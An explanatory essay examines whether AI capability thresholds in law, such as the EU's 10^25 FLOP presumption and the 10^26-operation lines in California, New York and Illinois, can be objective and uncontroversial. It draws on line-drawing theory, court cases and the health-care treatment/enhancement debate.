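# Whether regulatory thresholds for AI capability can be objective and uncontroversial

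## What do AI regulatory thresholds do, and which are in force?

A regulatory threshold is a value or condition that, when met, places additional duties on an AI model or its developer. The thresholds that legislators in Brussels and several American states have set since 2024 rest mostly on the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue. People reasonably question why a company's duties should begin at one number of operations rather than at half or double that number, and they disagree on the answer.

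AI laws need a threshold because the duties they impose are heavy and most models, such as those that sort photographs, transcribe speech or recommend songs, are harmless. The duties include testing a model for dangerous abilities, publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, paying outside auditors and reporting incidents to a state agency within days. If a law applied all of these to every model, students and small firms would have to write safety plans for harmless models, and the agency would have to read them. California's legislators gave this reason in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), where they set out to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may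 then need another law.

### What the lines measure

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Each round of adjustment takes an enormous quantity of additions and multiplications. One such step, on numbers with a movable decimal point, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and *training compute* is the total number of them that a developer uses to train a model. It is a total and not a speed, although engineers also write FLOPS, confusingly, for operations per second. A processor that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such processors working together would get there in under twelve days, and would reach 10^26 in just under four months. (Which operations belong in the total is a dispute of its own.)

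A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute set by legislators. The best known is the European Union's 10^25 FLOP. A *capability threshold* is defined by something a model can do or help a person do. California requires large developers to define their own thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Based on the statute's list of dangers, these capabilities would include expert-level help in making a biological weapon.

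A *risk threshold* is a level of expected harm, or a probability of a given harm, that someone considers unacceptable. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a rough one. According to MultiState, it barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The drafters quantified the harm but described its probability only as "unreasonable". A *developer-based threshold* depends on a property of the company rather than the model, such as annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

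Training compute and revenue are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what a rule is meant to address. A proxy can catch cases that the rule's purpose does not require (over-inclusion) and miss cases that it does (under-inclusion). Capability and risk are closer to that purpose but much harder to measure.

### The lines as they stand in December 2026

The EU's AI Act explicitly treats compute as a proxy, using it only as evidence of a model's capabilities. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model (roughly, one that can do many different tasks) is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to judge with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact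 capabilities. This is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the developer may try to disprove it.

The drafters expected the threshold to need updating. Recital 111 of the AI Act, in the copy hosted by Mishcon de Reya, calls it "initial" and says it should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. According to a European Commission Q&A (2024), the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were then making. Article 51 empowers and requires the Commission to amend the figure when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission has apparently not done so yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25, with no mark of amendment on Article 51, and no later act seems to have changed it.

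The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a second European threshold, a hundred times lower, for deciding which models count as general-purpose. As Technology's Legal Edge (2025) summarises the criterion, a model must have used at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A smaller model may still qualify if it is general enough, and a larger one may not if it does only one thing, such as forecasting the weather. A company that alters someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model if the alteration takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding law, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

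President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the American threshold in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Both numbers were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

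Three states have since put the 10^26 threshold into law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act was signed that December and rewritten in March 2026 as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws use nearly the same words to define a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. All three also add a tier of heavier requirements for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

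Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as one regulatory template. The legislatures' agreement on the same number would be some evidence for it if they had reached it separately, but if they worked from one draft, the draft mostly explains the agreement.

| Instrument | The line | Status in December 2026 | What follows from crossing it | Source |
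|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP: presumption of high-impact capabilities | In force, figure unchanged | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing; reduction of systemic risks; incident reports; cybersecurity | European Commission (the line) |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, plus ability to generate language, images or video | Non-binding, in use since 2025 | Documentation and transparency duties | Technology's Legal Edge (the line) |
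| EU guidelines, modified model | More than one third of the original model's training compute | Non-binding, in use since 2025 | The modifier takes on a provider's duties for its changes | The guidelines |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Heavier tier: published risk framework, summaries of risk assessments | AGORA |
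| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two lines | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; heavier tier must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines | Signed July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for the heavier tier; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Illinois General Assembly (bill as engrossed) |
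| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government, including results of safety tests | The order |

Only the European and Californian thresholds are in force in December 2026. Enforcement in New York starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the Illinois act enters into force the same month, according to Digital Policy Alert. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that has not become law, would also cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other.

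The thresholds cover different developers. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but its developer has no duties under the California statute. A start-up with 50 million dollars in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would face the full set of EU duties, because Article 51 has no revenue test. In California it would only have to publish a short transparency report and report any critical safety incident. New York would also regulate the start-up, but the clause on civil penalties mentions only large frontier developers, so the start-up could not be fined under that clause for neglecting its duties.

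### Lines that call for scrutiny and lines that stop a release

A threshold needs stronger justification when the consequences of crossing it are more severe. Suppose that ten models cross a threshold and only one is dangerous. If developers must then file a report, nine of them have written an unnecessary one. If they are barred from releasing their models, nine useful products stay off the market, and their developers will want to know exactly why the threshold was set where it was. A rough proxy may be good enough for requiring a report, but it is very hard to defend as the sole basis for a ban.

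Legislators seem to have seen this, since none of the compute thresholds in the table stops a release by itself. New York's comes closest, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and a company that files it and pays its share of the costs has met the condition, whatever its model can do. The 2025 bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk does not appear in the amended act. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that the earlier version applied to developers who had spent over 100 million dollars on training compute; the amended one uses the revenue threshold instead. The 10^26 threshold did not change, perhaps because so little depended on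 it.

The EU's outright bans on AI practices do not depend on compute, so they apply to small models as well as large ones. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, which takes effect in December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

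In practice, laws that require scrutiny can also prohibit a release. A large developer in California or New York must publish its risk framework and comply with it. If a company has committed in its framework not to release a model past a certain capability without certain safeguards, releasing one anyway breaks the law. In New York, the attorney general may then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. However, the developer sets this threshold itself and may change it, provided that it publishes the revised framework with a justification within thirty days.

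According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros. Crossing the 10^25 threshold gives a developer additional duties. It does not automatically trigger any of these measures, but breaching the duties can lead to the fine.

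Legislators also tend to attach more duties to a threshold once it exists. California attached reporting duties to 10^26. Illinois adopted the same figure and, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, added annual audits that neither California nor New York requires. Lau and colleagues relay an account that the rewritten federal bill would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Each addition may be sensible, but the argument for the number supported only light duties, so heavier ones need further justification.

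A threshold that triggers only light duties can still be criticized. A developer who stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to file anything under SB 53, however dangerous the model is; the statute only encourages reports of incidents with models below its threshold. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the light reporting requirements don't make up for that.

### Objective in what sense, and acceptable to whom?

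California's legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". They used "objective" to describe the reports, not the threshold that determines who must write them. Applied to a threshold, the word could mean several things. A threshold has *measurement objectivity* if different competent people who apply the test get the same result. It lies at a *natural boundary* if something changes abruptly at that point, as water does at its freezing point. It has *value neutrality* if someone could set it without choosing between contested values, such as safety and the benefits of a faster release. A threshold can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. For example, two engineers may agree exactly on how much compute was used to train a model but have no reason to think that anything changes at 10^26 operations.

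Getting a threshold accepted is a separate difficulty, because the parties want different things from it. A company just above the threshold must pay to meet requirements that a rival just below it avoids. A government may fear that a strict threshold at home will help another country take the lead. Most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt had no part in choosing the number, and they disagree about how much danger to accept in exchange for better medicine or cheaper software. Could all these parties accept one threshold as fair without first settling that disagreement, and would it have to be objective in any of these senses?

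## When is a threshold arbitrary, and when is it objective?

Developers who call the 10^26 threshold arbitrary could mean three things. They could mean that the law needs no line, because every developer should have the same duties or none should have any. They could accept the need for a line but object that nobody has given a reason for 10^26 rather than 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Or they could think that legislators measured the wrong quantity, in which case no number of operations would satisfy them. A wrong number is a very different fault from a wrong quantity. If a law applied to every model whose name had more than ten letters, everyone could apply it without dispute, but changing ten to nine or eleven would not improve it.

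### One operation fewer

People who object to the exact number are almost always right, and an ancient puzzle explains why. The sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap") starts from the observation that if you take one grain of sand from a heap, you still have a heap. Repeat this often enough and a single grain is a heap. The argument works just as well on training compute:

1. A model trained with 10^27 operations warrants scrutiny.
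2. If a model warrants scrutiny, so does a model trained with one operation fewer.
3. Therefore, after enough steps, a model trained with a single operation warrants scrutiny.

Each step seems undeniable, since one operation in 10^27 makes no detectable difference, but the conclusion is absurd. Philosophers still disagree about what goes wrong. Some hold that there is a sharp boundary but that we cannot know where it is. Others hold that "this model warrants scrutiny" becomes slightly less true with each step, until it is plainly false. Legislators don't have to settle this, because the argument also works in reverse. If we start with a harmless model and add one operation at a time, it will seem that no model ever warrants scrutiny. Since the argument supports regulating everything and regulating nothing equally well, it gives legislators no reason to do either.

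*Drawing the Line*, a LibreTexts textbook page on vague words, uses the term "line-drawing fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that two things do not differ because no definite line separates them. *Non-epistemic Uncertainty and the Problem of Legal Line-Drawing* makes the related point that we may be morally required to treat two kinds of case in sharply different ways, although nothing requires us to put the break at one particular point.

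The paradox also applies only to small changes. Moving the line by one operation cannot matter, but moving it from 10^26 to 10^25 can, because that would bring in models that are much smaller and cheaper to train. There is therefore usually a range within which the choice of number is arbitrary and outside which it is wrong. The width of that range depends on the facts. Legislators who choose a round number such as 10^26 at least do not claim more precision than they have.

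### Exact, natural and neutral

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour has measurement objectivity, since two police officers with working radar guns will get the same reading. It does not lie at a natural boundary, because a crash at 71 is hardly worse than a crash at 69. It is also not value-neutral, because a lower limit saves lives but lengthens journeys, and someone has to decide how to trade safety against travel time. A voting age of 18 is similar. Anyone can check a birth certificate, but people do not acquire political judgement overnight, and the choice between 16 and 18 depends partly on whether one sees voting as a right of everyone who lives under the laws or as something that requires maturity. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, observe that lawmakers draw lines even where there is no natural place for them.

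Finding a natural boundary would not settle the question of values. Water freezes at 0 °C whatever anyone thinks, so a town council has a good reason to start gritting its roads at that temperature and not at 5 °C, but it still has to decide whether safer roads are worth the money. A choice is neutral when hardly anyone minds which way it goes. Driving on the left or the right is an example, because everyone needs a rule and either will do. AI thresholds are different because moving one adds duties for some companies or removes them for others.

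In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues call training compute "objective and quantifiable". This is a claim about measuring compute, not about where to set a threshold. They concede that compute is not a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be, and they recommend using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

### Rules and standards

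Legislators could avoid an exact number by describing what worries them instead. Legal theorists call a requirement a *rule* if lawmakers fix its content in advance, and a *standard* if judges or officials work out its content case by case. "Do not drive above 70" is a rule, and "do not drive dangerously" is a standard. The 10^26 threshold is a rule, whereas New York's 2025 bill included a standard, a ban on releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable" risk.

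Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), compared how much work rules and standards require. A rule takes more work beforehand, because lawmakers must work out where to draw the line. A standard takes more work afterwards, because people must predict what an official will decide, and the official must decide each case. Rules therefore save work when the same situation comes up often, as speeding does. A great many companies need to know that an AI law does not cover them, and with a threshold of 10^26 training operations they can see this at once. This is a reason to use a rule for AI, even though few companies train models above that threshold, which might seem to favour a standard on Kaplow's argument.

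Rules give the wrong result in some cases because they rest on generalisations. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because dogs annoy diners. The ban keeps out a quiet dog but does nothing about a noisy child. The staff could make an exception whenever the ban fails to serve its purpose, but then they would be applying the purpose instead of the ban, and customers could no longer predict who would get in. On this view, a rule that people can rely on will be somewhat over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Kaplow points out that lawmakers can reduce these errors by writing a more detailed rule, although it will take more work to write and to follow.

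Cass Sunstein added in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that a clear rule invites evasion, since people can cause the same harm by doing something just outside it. A developer who stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the American statutes would be doing this. But he also noted that people who disagree about fundamental questions can often agree on a rule.

The EU's rebuttable presumption is a compromise. Developers can contest it, but officials then have to make the laborious individual judgement that a simple rule would have avoided.

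### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Regulators can choose a low threshold that catches 20 models, 8 of them dangerous, or a high threshold that catches 10 models, 6 of them dangerous. Real regulators would not know so precisely what each threshold would catch.

| | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
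|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low line | 20 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| High line | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The low line avoids two misses but adds eight false alarms. If each miss does harm M and each false alarm does harm F, the total harm is 2M + 12F with the low line and 4M + 4F with the high line. The low line is therefore better only if 2M is greater than 8F, meaning a miss must do more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

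We cannot learn how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm by testing the models. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic may think a miss is thousands of times worse. Someone who finds the danger speculative and cares about open research may think it is only twice as bad. They could agree on every number in the table and still choose different thresholds, without either being mistaken.

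People do not need to agree on the exact ratio, however. Regulating all 100 models would produce no misses and 90 false alarms, which is better than the low line only if a miss is more than 39 times as bad as a false alarm. So of these three options, someone who puts the ratio at five and someone who puts it at thirty would both choose the low line.

Mistakes about the facts can matter as much as differences in values. If the low line caught 7 dangerous models instead of 8, there would be 3 misses and 13 false alarms, and a miss would have to be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm for the low line to be better. The duties that the line triggers also matter, because a false alarm does much more harm if crossing the line blocks a release than if it only requires a report.

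Nobody can place a line sensibly without knowing what happens to those who cross it. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, asks readers to imagine a hundred women standing in order of height and to say where the "tall" ones begin. The question has no sensible answer until we know the purpose, since reaching a high shelf and playing professional basketball call for different cutoffs. Kolber argues that American jurors face much the same problem when deciding whether a reckless killing was manslaughter or murder. In many states the two crimes differ only in how extreme the recklessness was, and courts do not ordinarily tell jurors what sentence each one carries.

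Kolber is also wary of judges who borrow a line from another state where crossing it has different consequences. If one family grounds its children for a day and another for a month, he notes, the shared name does not make the punishments comparable. Similarly, legislators have attached heavier duties to the 10^26 threshold than President Biden's executive order did, so a ratio of costs that justified the number in the order may not justify it in Illinois.

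### What courts ask of a line

Courts have had to decide when a line is so arbitrary that it is unlawful. In *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Kentucky tax of 20 cents on every $100 of debt secured by a recorded mortgage. Loans that matured within five years were exempt. A utility owed about $37,600 on $18,805,000 of thirty-year bonds, paid under protest and sued. The Court held that the tax denied the company equal protection of the laws. Justice Sutherland wrote for the majority that two loans might be identical except that one ran for 60 months and the other for 59, and only the longer one would be taxed.

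Justice Holmes gave a classic defence of line-drawing in a dissent. He wrote that if the law is to distinguish night from day or childhood from maturity, it has to fix a point where one becomes the other, and any such point looks arbitrary to someone who ignores the need for it. He thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". He also defended using the length of a loan to decide whether it was taxed. The legislature could reasonably tax large transactions in the money market and exempt small loans to needy borrowers, and it had decided that a term of five years separated the two. If that was right in most cases, a few exceptions did not matter.

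Holmes and Sutherland were partly addressing different complaints. Sutherland accepted that Kentucky could charge more for a longer loan, because recording it was worth more to the lender, but he objected to using length to decide who paid nothing. In effect, he thought the state had chosen the wrong quantity for that purpose, and the comparison of 60 months with 59 only illustrated the unfairness. Holmes could answer this objection with his point about large and small loans, provided that long loans really were mostly large, but not with his point about night and day. American courts now generally review economic regulation as leniently as Holmes wanted.

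European judges ask for a fuller justification. The European Court of Justice's *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008) concerned the EU's emissions trading scheme, in which industrial plants must hand over allowances for the greenhouse gases they emit. The scheme covered steel but left out chemicals and non-ferrous metals such as aluminium. Steelmakers argued that this was unequal treatment, and the French court hearing their case noted that the plastics and aluminium industries emitted the same gases and competed with steel.

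EU law requires an objective justification for treating comparable situations differently. The Court used the purpose of the scheme to judge whether the industries were comparable. It found that they were, because all greenhouse gas emissions can contribute to dangerous climate change, and it rejected the EU institutions' argument that comparability depended on how much each industry emitted. The EU therefore had to justify leaving two of the industries out. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, summarises the test as requiring the difference in treatment to rest on "an objective and reasonable criterion".

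The Court found that the EU was justified in including steel but leaving out the chemical and non-ferrous metal industries. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine v. Premier Minister*, there were so many chemical plants that including them would have made the new scheme harder to administer, and the non-ferrous metal industry's direct emissions differed substantially from steel's. The Court therefore took the amount of emissions into account when deciding whether the EU could leave an industry out, although it had treated that amount as irrelevant to whether the industries were comparable. The directive also provided for a review of its coverage, and in January 2008, months before the judgment, the Commission had proposed adding both industries.

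If a developer challenged the EU's 10^25 threshold in the same way, the Court would probably regard models just above and just below it as comparable, because they are almost equally dangerous. The EU would then need an objective reason for treating them differently, such as keeping the number of supervised models manageable. *Arcelor* suggests that such a reason can be enough, at least for a new scheme that legislators expect to revise. But if the EU won, that would show only that its threshold was one of many it could lawfully have chosen.

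### When reasons run out

Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that officials can rationally choose an option even when they have no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. He distinguishes a *first-order reason*, which favours one option over the others, from a *second-order reason*, which favours making some choice or other. In one of his examples, the US Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether to list the flat-tailed horned lizard as a threatened species. Biologists had estimated its numbers by counting droppings, but both sides in the lawsuit over his decision agreed that this method was discredited. A newer method, marking lizards and seeing how many were found again, had not yet produced reliable results. The statute did not let the Secretary wait. He found that the population was viable, and an appeals court overturned his finding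 because the evidence did not support it.

Vermeule replies that the evidence did not support the opposite finding either. He thinks that if a court would have to overturn either option for the same lack of reasons, it is probably asking for reasons that nobody could give. Telling the Secretary to err on the side of caution does not help, because that depends on the same choice between misses and false alarms. The Secretary must first decide whether it is worse to leave a threatened species off the list or to list one that is doing well.

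By this test, the choice between 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations is rationally arbitrary, because anyone who attacks one number for lack of reasons could attack the other on the same grounds. Choosing between 10^26 and 10^23 is not arbitrary, since the lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models but also burden many more developers.

Vermeule still expects officials to find out more when they easily can. When the National Park Service allowed more cruise ships into Glacier Bay in Alaska, the record showed that it could have done inexpensive studies of the likely harm, and he agrees with the court that it should have. Legislators choosing an AI threshold could similarly count how many existing models each candidate number would cover. Gersen and Vermeule (2016) add in *Thin Rationality Review* that officials have limited time, information and resources, and often have good reason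 to settle for a less than ideal decision.

Officials may also plead uncertainty to hide favouritism or ideological bias. Vermeule accepts this but thinks they can hide such motives just as well behind a confident calculation of risk. He suggests that officials should sometimes flip a coin, which is at least impartial. He also discusses copying what others have done, though this may give officials no information if the others were copying too.

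Judge Richard Posner drew a different lesson in *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a case that Vermeule cites. The department had told a dealer in lions and tigers that he needed a fence eight feet high, and it presented this as an interpretation of his existing duty to contain the animals securely. Posner wrote that nobody could derive eight feet, as opposed to seven and a half or nine, from that duty. The number might well be reasonable, but it was a choice, so the department had to publish a proposal and invite comments before adopting it. Nobody can derive 10^26 from a duty to prevent catastrophes either, so it matters who chooses that number and how, even if it is reasonable.

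### Replacing the cliff with a slope

The exact position of a line matters so much because crossing it has a large effect. Kolber calls a law *bumpy* if a small change in the facts sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes has none, and *smooth* if gradual changes in the facts lead to gradual changes in the outcome. Many American states used to deny compensation to accident victims who were even slightly at fault. Most now reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, which is much smoother.

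Legislators could also make AI duties increase gradually with training compute. Suppose a law requires 1,000 hours of outside testing for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and none for the rest. A developer who stops at 9 × 10^25 avoids all of it. If the hours instead rose linearly with the exponent, from none at 10^25 to 1,000 at 10^26, that model would need about 954 hours of testing, and its developer would save only about 46 hours by stopping short. There would be little reason to stay just below 10^26 or to argue about whether the number should be slightly higher.

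The slope also has drawbacks. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations now need testing, and someone still has to choose the slope's starting point and steepness. The slope also spreads errors out without necessarily reducing them. If legislators set the cliff too low by a factor of two, every model in the gap gets 1,000 hours of unnecessary testing. If they set the whole slope too low by the same factor, each model on it gets at most about 300 unnecessary hours, but more models are affected. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute, the total unnecessary testing is the same. Smoothing clearly helps when one large error is worse than several small ones, as with years in prison, but it is less obvious that hours of testing work this way.

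Some duties, such as reporting an incident, are also hard to divide, though others, such as auditing, can be scaled down. A sharp line is also easier to use. Kolber accepts that police officers deciding whether they can arrest someone without a warrant are better off with the line between felonies and misdemeanours than with a sliding scale of seriousness. A small company without lawyers may likewise prefer one number to a formula.

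In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, Katz and Sandroni raise a more fundamental difficulty. To give a case 60 per cent of some treatment, we need to be able to say that it is 60 per cent of the way there, or at least to rank it against other cases. They argue that we generally cannot, for reasons familiar from the theory of social choice, which studies how to combine several rankings into one. Suppose that three AI models rank as follows on three dangers, with 1 as the most dangerous:

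| | Helping to design pathogens | Breaking into computers | Acting without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose model B is more dangerous than model A in two of three respects, C is more dangerous than B in two, and A is more dangerous than C in two. Each model is then more dangerous than one of the others in most respects and less dangerous than the other, so we cannot decide which should have the heaviest duties by counting respects. Training compute avoids this problem by putting all models in a single order, but only by size. Legislators who want to grade duties by danger have to decide how much each kind of danger counts, and people who most fear pathogens will grade the models differently from people who most fear cyberattacks.

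## How has health care used a public criterion to limit what society owes?

Health services also have to compare unlike harms, and they have done so for much longer than AI regulators. Nearly every wealthy country guarantees its residents a wide range of medical care, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care*, all of these systems leave out some kinds of service, such as cosmetic surgery. A surgeon may use similar techniques to rebuild a breast after cancer and to enlarge a healthy one. If society owes patients only the first operation, taxpayers with very different ideas of a good life need to be able to see a difference between the two.

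Since the early 1980s, the philosopher Norman Daniels, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has defended the answer that disease has taken something from the first patient but not from the second. This is an example of a *public criterion*, a standard for how far shared duties extend, which people with different values can apply by common methods and accept as fair.

### From disease to duty

Daniels's argument runs roughly as follows:

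1. Society has a duty to protect people's opportunities, and disease reduces them.
2. Disease is a departure from the way members of our species normally function.
3. Doctors and scientists can identify such departures by methods that people with different values share.
4. Society therefore owes people care that prevents or treats disease, and its duty ends roughly where normal functioning has returned.

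Bioethicists call care on one side of this line *treatment* and care on the other *enhancement*. The same procedure can be either. Surgery to strengthen a cyclist's ankle is treatment after an injury but enhancement if she only wants to win more races.

Daniels took the duty in the first premise from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) holds that people with equal talent and ambition should have equal prospects, whatever family they come from. Rawls assumed for simplicity that everyone stays healthy for life. Daniels dropped that assumption and widened opportunity from access to jobs to the whole range of lives a person could reasonably choose in a given society. *Enhancement Uses of Medical Technology* explains that a person's fair share of that range still depends on their skills and talents. A violinist who loses her hearing has a claim to treatment, but a man with an ordinary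 ear for music has no claim to a better one. McGee, in *Ethical Issues in Enhancement*, describes the aim as making people normal competitors rather than equal ones.

Health can help limit what society owes because it has a maximum. Income can always go up, but once people function normally, they cannot become any healthier in Daniels's sense. He contrasts this with the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, under which almost any disappointment would count as ill health and almost any service as health care.

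The second premise draws on the philosopher Christopher Boorse's *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). Boorse defines an organ's function as what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. A person has a disease if one of their organs works much less efficiently than is typical for their *reference class*, which he takes to be members of the species of the same sex and age group. If a boy's pituitary gland releases hardly any growth hormone while the glands of other boys his age release plenty, his gland is malfunctioning, whether or not anyone minds being short. Boorse accepted that the exact point at which low efficiency becomes abnormal is a matter of convention.

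Growth hormone also illustrates the third premise. Doctors diagnose a deficiency by measuring pituitary hormones and scanning the gland for structural abnormalities, according to Calabria's *Growth Hormone Deficiency in Children*. Parents who disagree sharply about how much height matters can still agree on what the test results show.

Daniels claimed less for the line between disease and its absence than Boorse did. In *Health-Care Needs and Distributive Justice* (1981), he wrote that, for his purposes, the line needed only to be uncontroversial in most cases and discoverable by publicly acceptable methods, mainly those of biomedical science. In *Negative and Positive Genetic Interventions* (1998), he conceded that the distinction between treatment and enhancement is at best "an imperfect guide" to what society must provide. Society may not owe a patient a hugely expensive treatment that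 barely helps, even though she is ill. And because pregnancy is not a disease, anyone who thinks society should pay for abortions has to give some other reason, such as women's equality.

### Johnny and Billy

In 1990 David Allen, a specialist in children's hormones, and Norman Fost, a paediatrician and bioethicist, published a case that strongly challenges the argument. Johnny and Billy are both 11 and would grow to about 160 cm (5 feet 3 inches) without treatment. Johnny's parents are of average height, but a brain tumour has left him with too little growth hormone. Billy's hormone levels are normal, and he is short because his parents are extremely short.

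By Daniels's criterion, Johnny has a claim to growth hormone and Billy does not. But neither boy chose to be short, classmates will tease them both, and both will have trouble reaching high shelves. Allen and Fost concluded that the cause of a child's shortness should not decide who is entitled to treatment. *Treating Short Stature with Growth Hormone* (Colsman, Sandberg and colleagues, 2005) reports that the two later proposed that doctors should treat children whose shortness disables them, whatever its cause, until they can expect to reach the 5th percentile of adult height.

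Daniels does not deny that the boys' situations are alike. *From Chance to Choice*, which he wrote with Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, grants that there is something "morally arbitrary" about helping people with disadvantages that come from disease but not those with normal disadvantages, in a passage Fox quotes in *The New Atlantis*. In the terms used above for AI thresholds, this is a complaint about the quantity being measured, not the number chosen as the cutoff. Disease is a proxy for lost opportunity, and Billy is a case of under-inclusion. Moving the hormone level at which doctors diagnose a deficiency would not help him, because his hormone level is not what holds him back.

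That book still keeps the distinction. *Genetic Enhancement and Parental Obligation* (Herzberg, 2007) notes that the book recommends it to policy makers as a "rule of thumb" for deciding what to fund first. A rule of thumb can be worth keeping despite one bad result if every other rule gives worse ones, so the case for the criterion depends on the alternatives.

### Normal function, capability or welfare

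Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin compared three alternatives in *Determining "medical necessity" in mental health practice* (1994, reprinted as Daniels and Sabin, 2010). They wanted to know which kinds of mental suffering insurance should cover, but their models apply equally well to the two boys.

| Model | When a person has a claim to help | Johnny | Billy | What an insurer must find out |
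|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal function | Disease or disability reduces their functioning | Yes | No | Whether a doctor can diagnose a disease |
| Capability | They lack a capability that others have, whatever the cause | Yes, if shortness limits him | Yes, if shortness limits him | How much each disadvantage matters |
| Welfare | They suffer from something that they did not choose and cannot overcome by choice | Only if he is unhappy | Only if he is unhappy | How much each person suffers and whether they could help it |

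Sabin and Daniels proposed three practical tests for choosing between the models. The public and clinicians should regard a model's distinctions as fair, administrators should be able to apply the model in practice, and society should be able to afford the results.

The capability model treats Johnny and Billy alike, which is its great attraction. But an insurer would have to consider every other unchosen disadvantage too. Daniels's encyclopedia entry mentions low manual dexterity and low intelligence as conditions such a theory might cover even within the normal range. Someone would have to decide whether clumsiness is worse than shyness, and whether either is worse than being 160 cm tall, and people who value sport will rank these differently from people who value conversation.

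Under the welfare model, an insurer would have to judge how unhappy each applicant was and could not rely on a laboratory test. McGee also reports a worry about *moral hazard*, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when insurance rewards it. If suffering alone justified a claim, people would have less reason to deal with ordinary unhappiness themselves. He gives two of Daniels's examples, a shy patient with bipolar disorder and an unhappy husband. The husband may well suffer more, but only the patient has a condition that a psychiatrist can diagnose.

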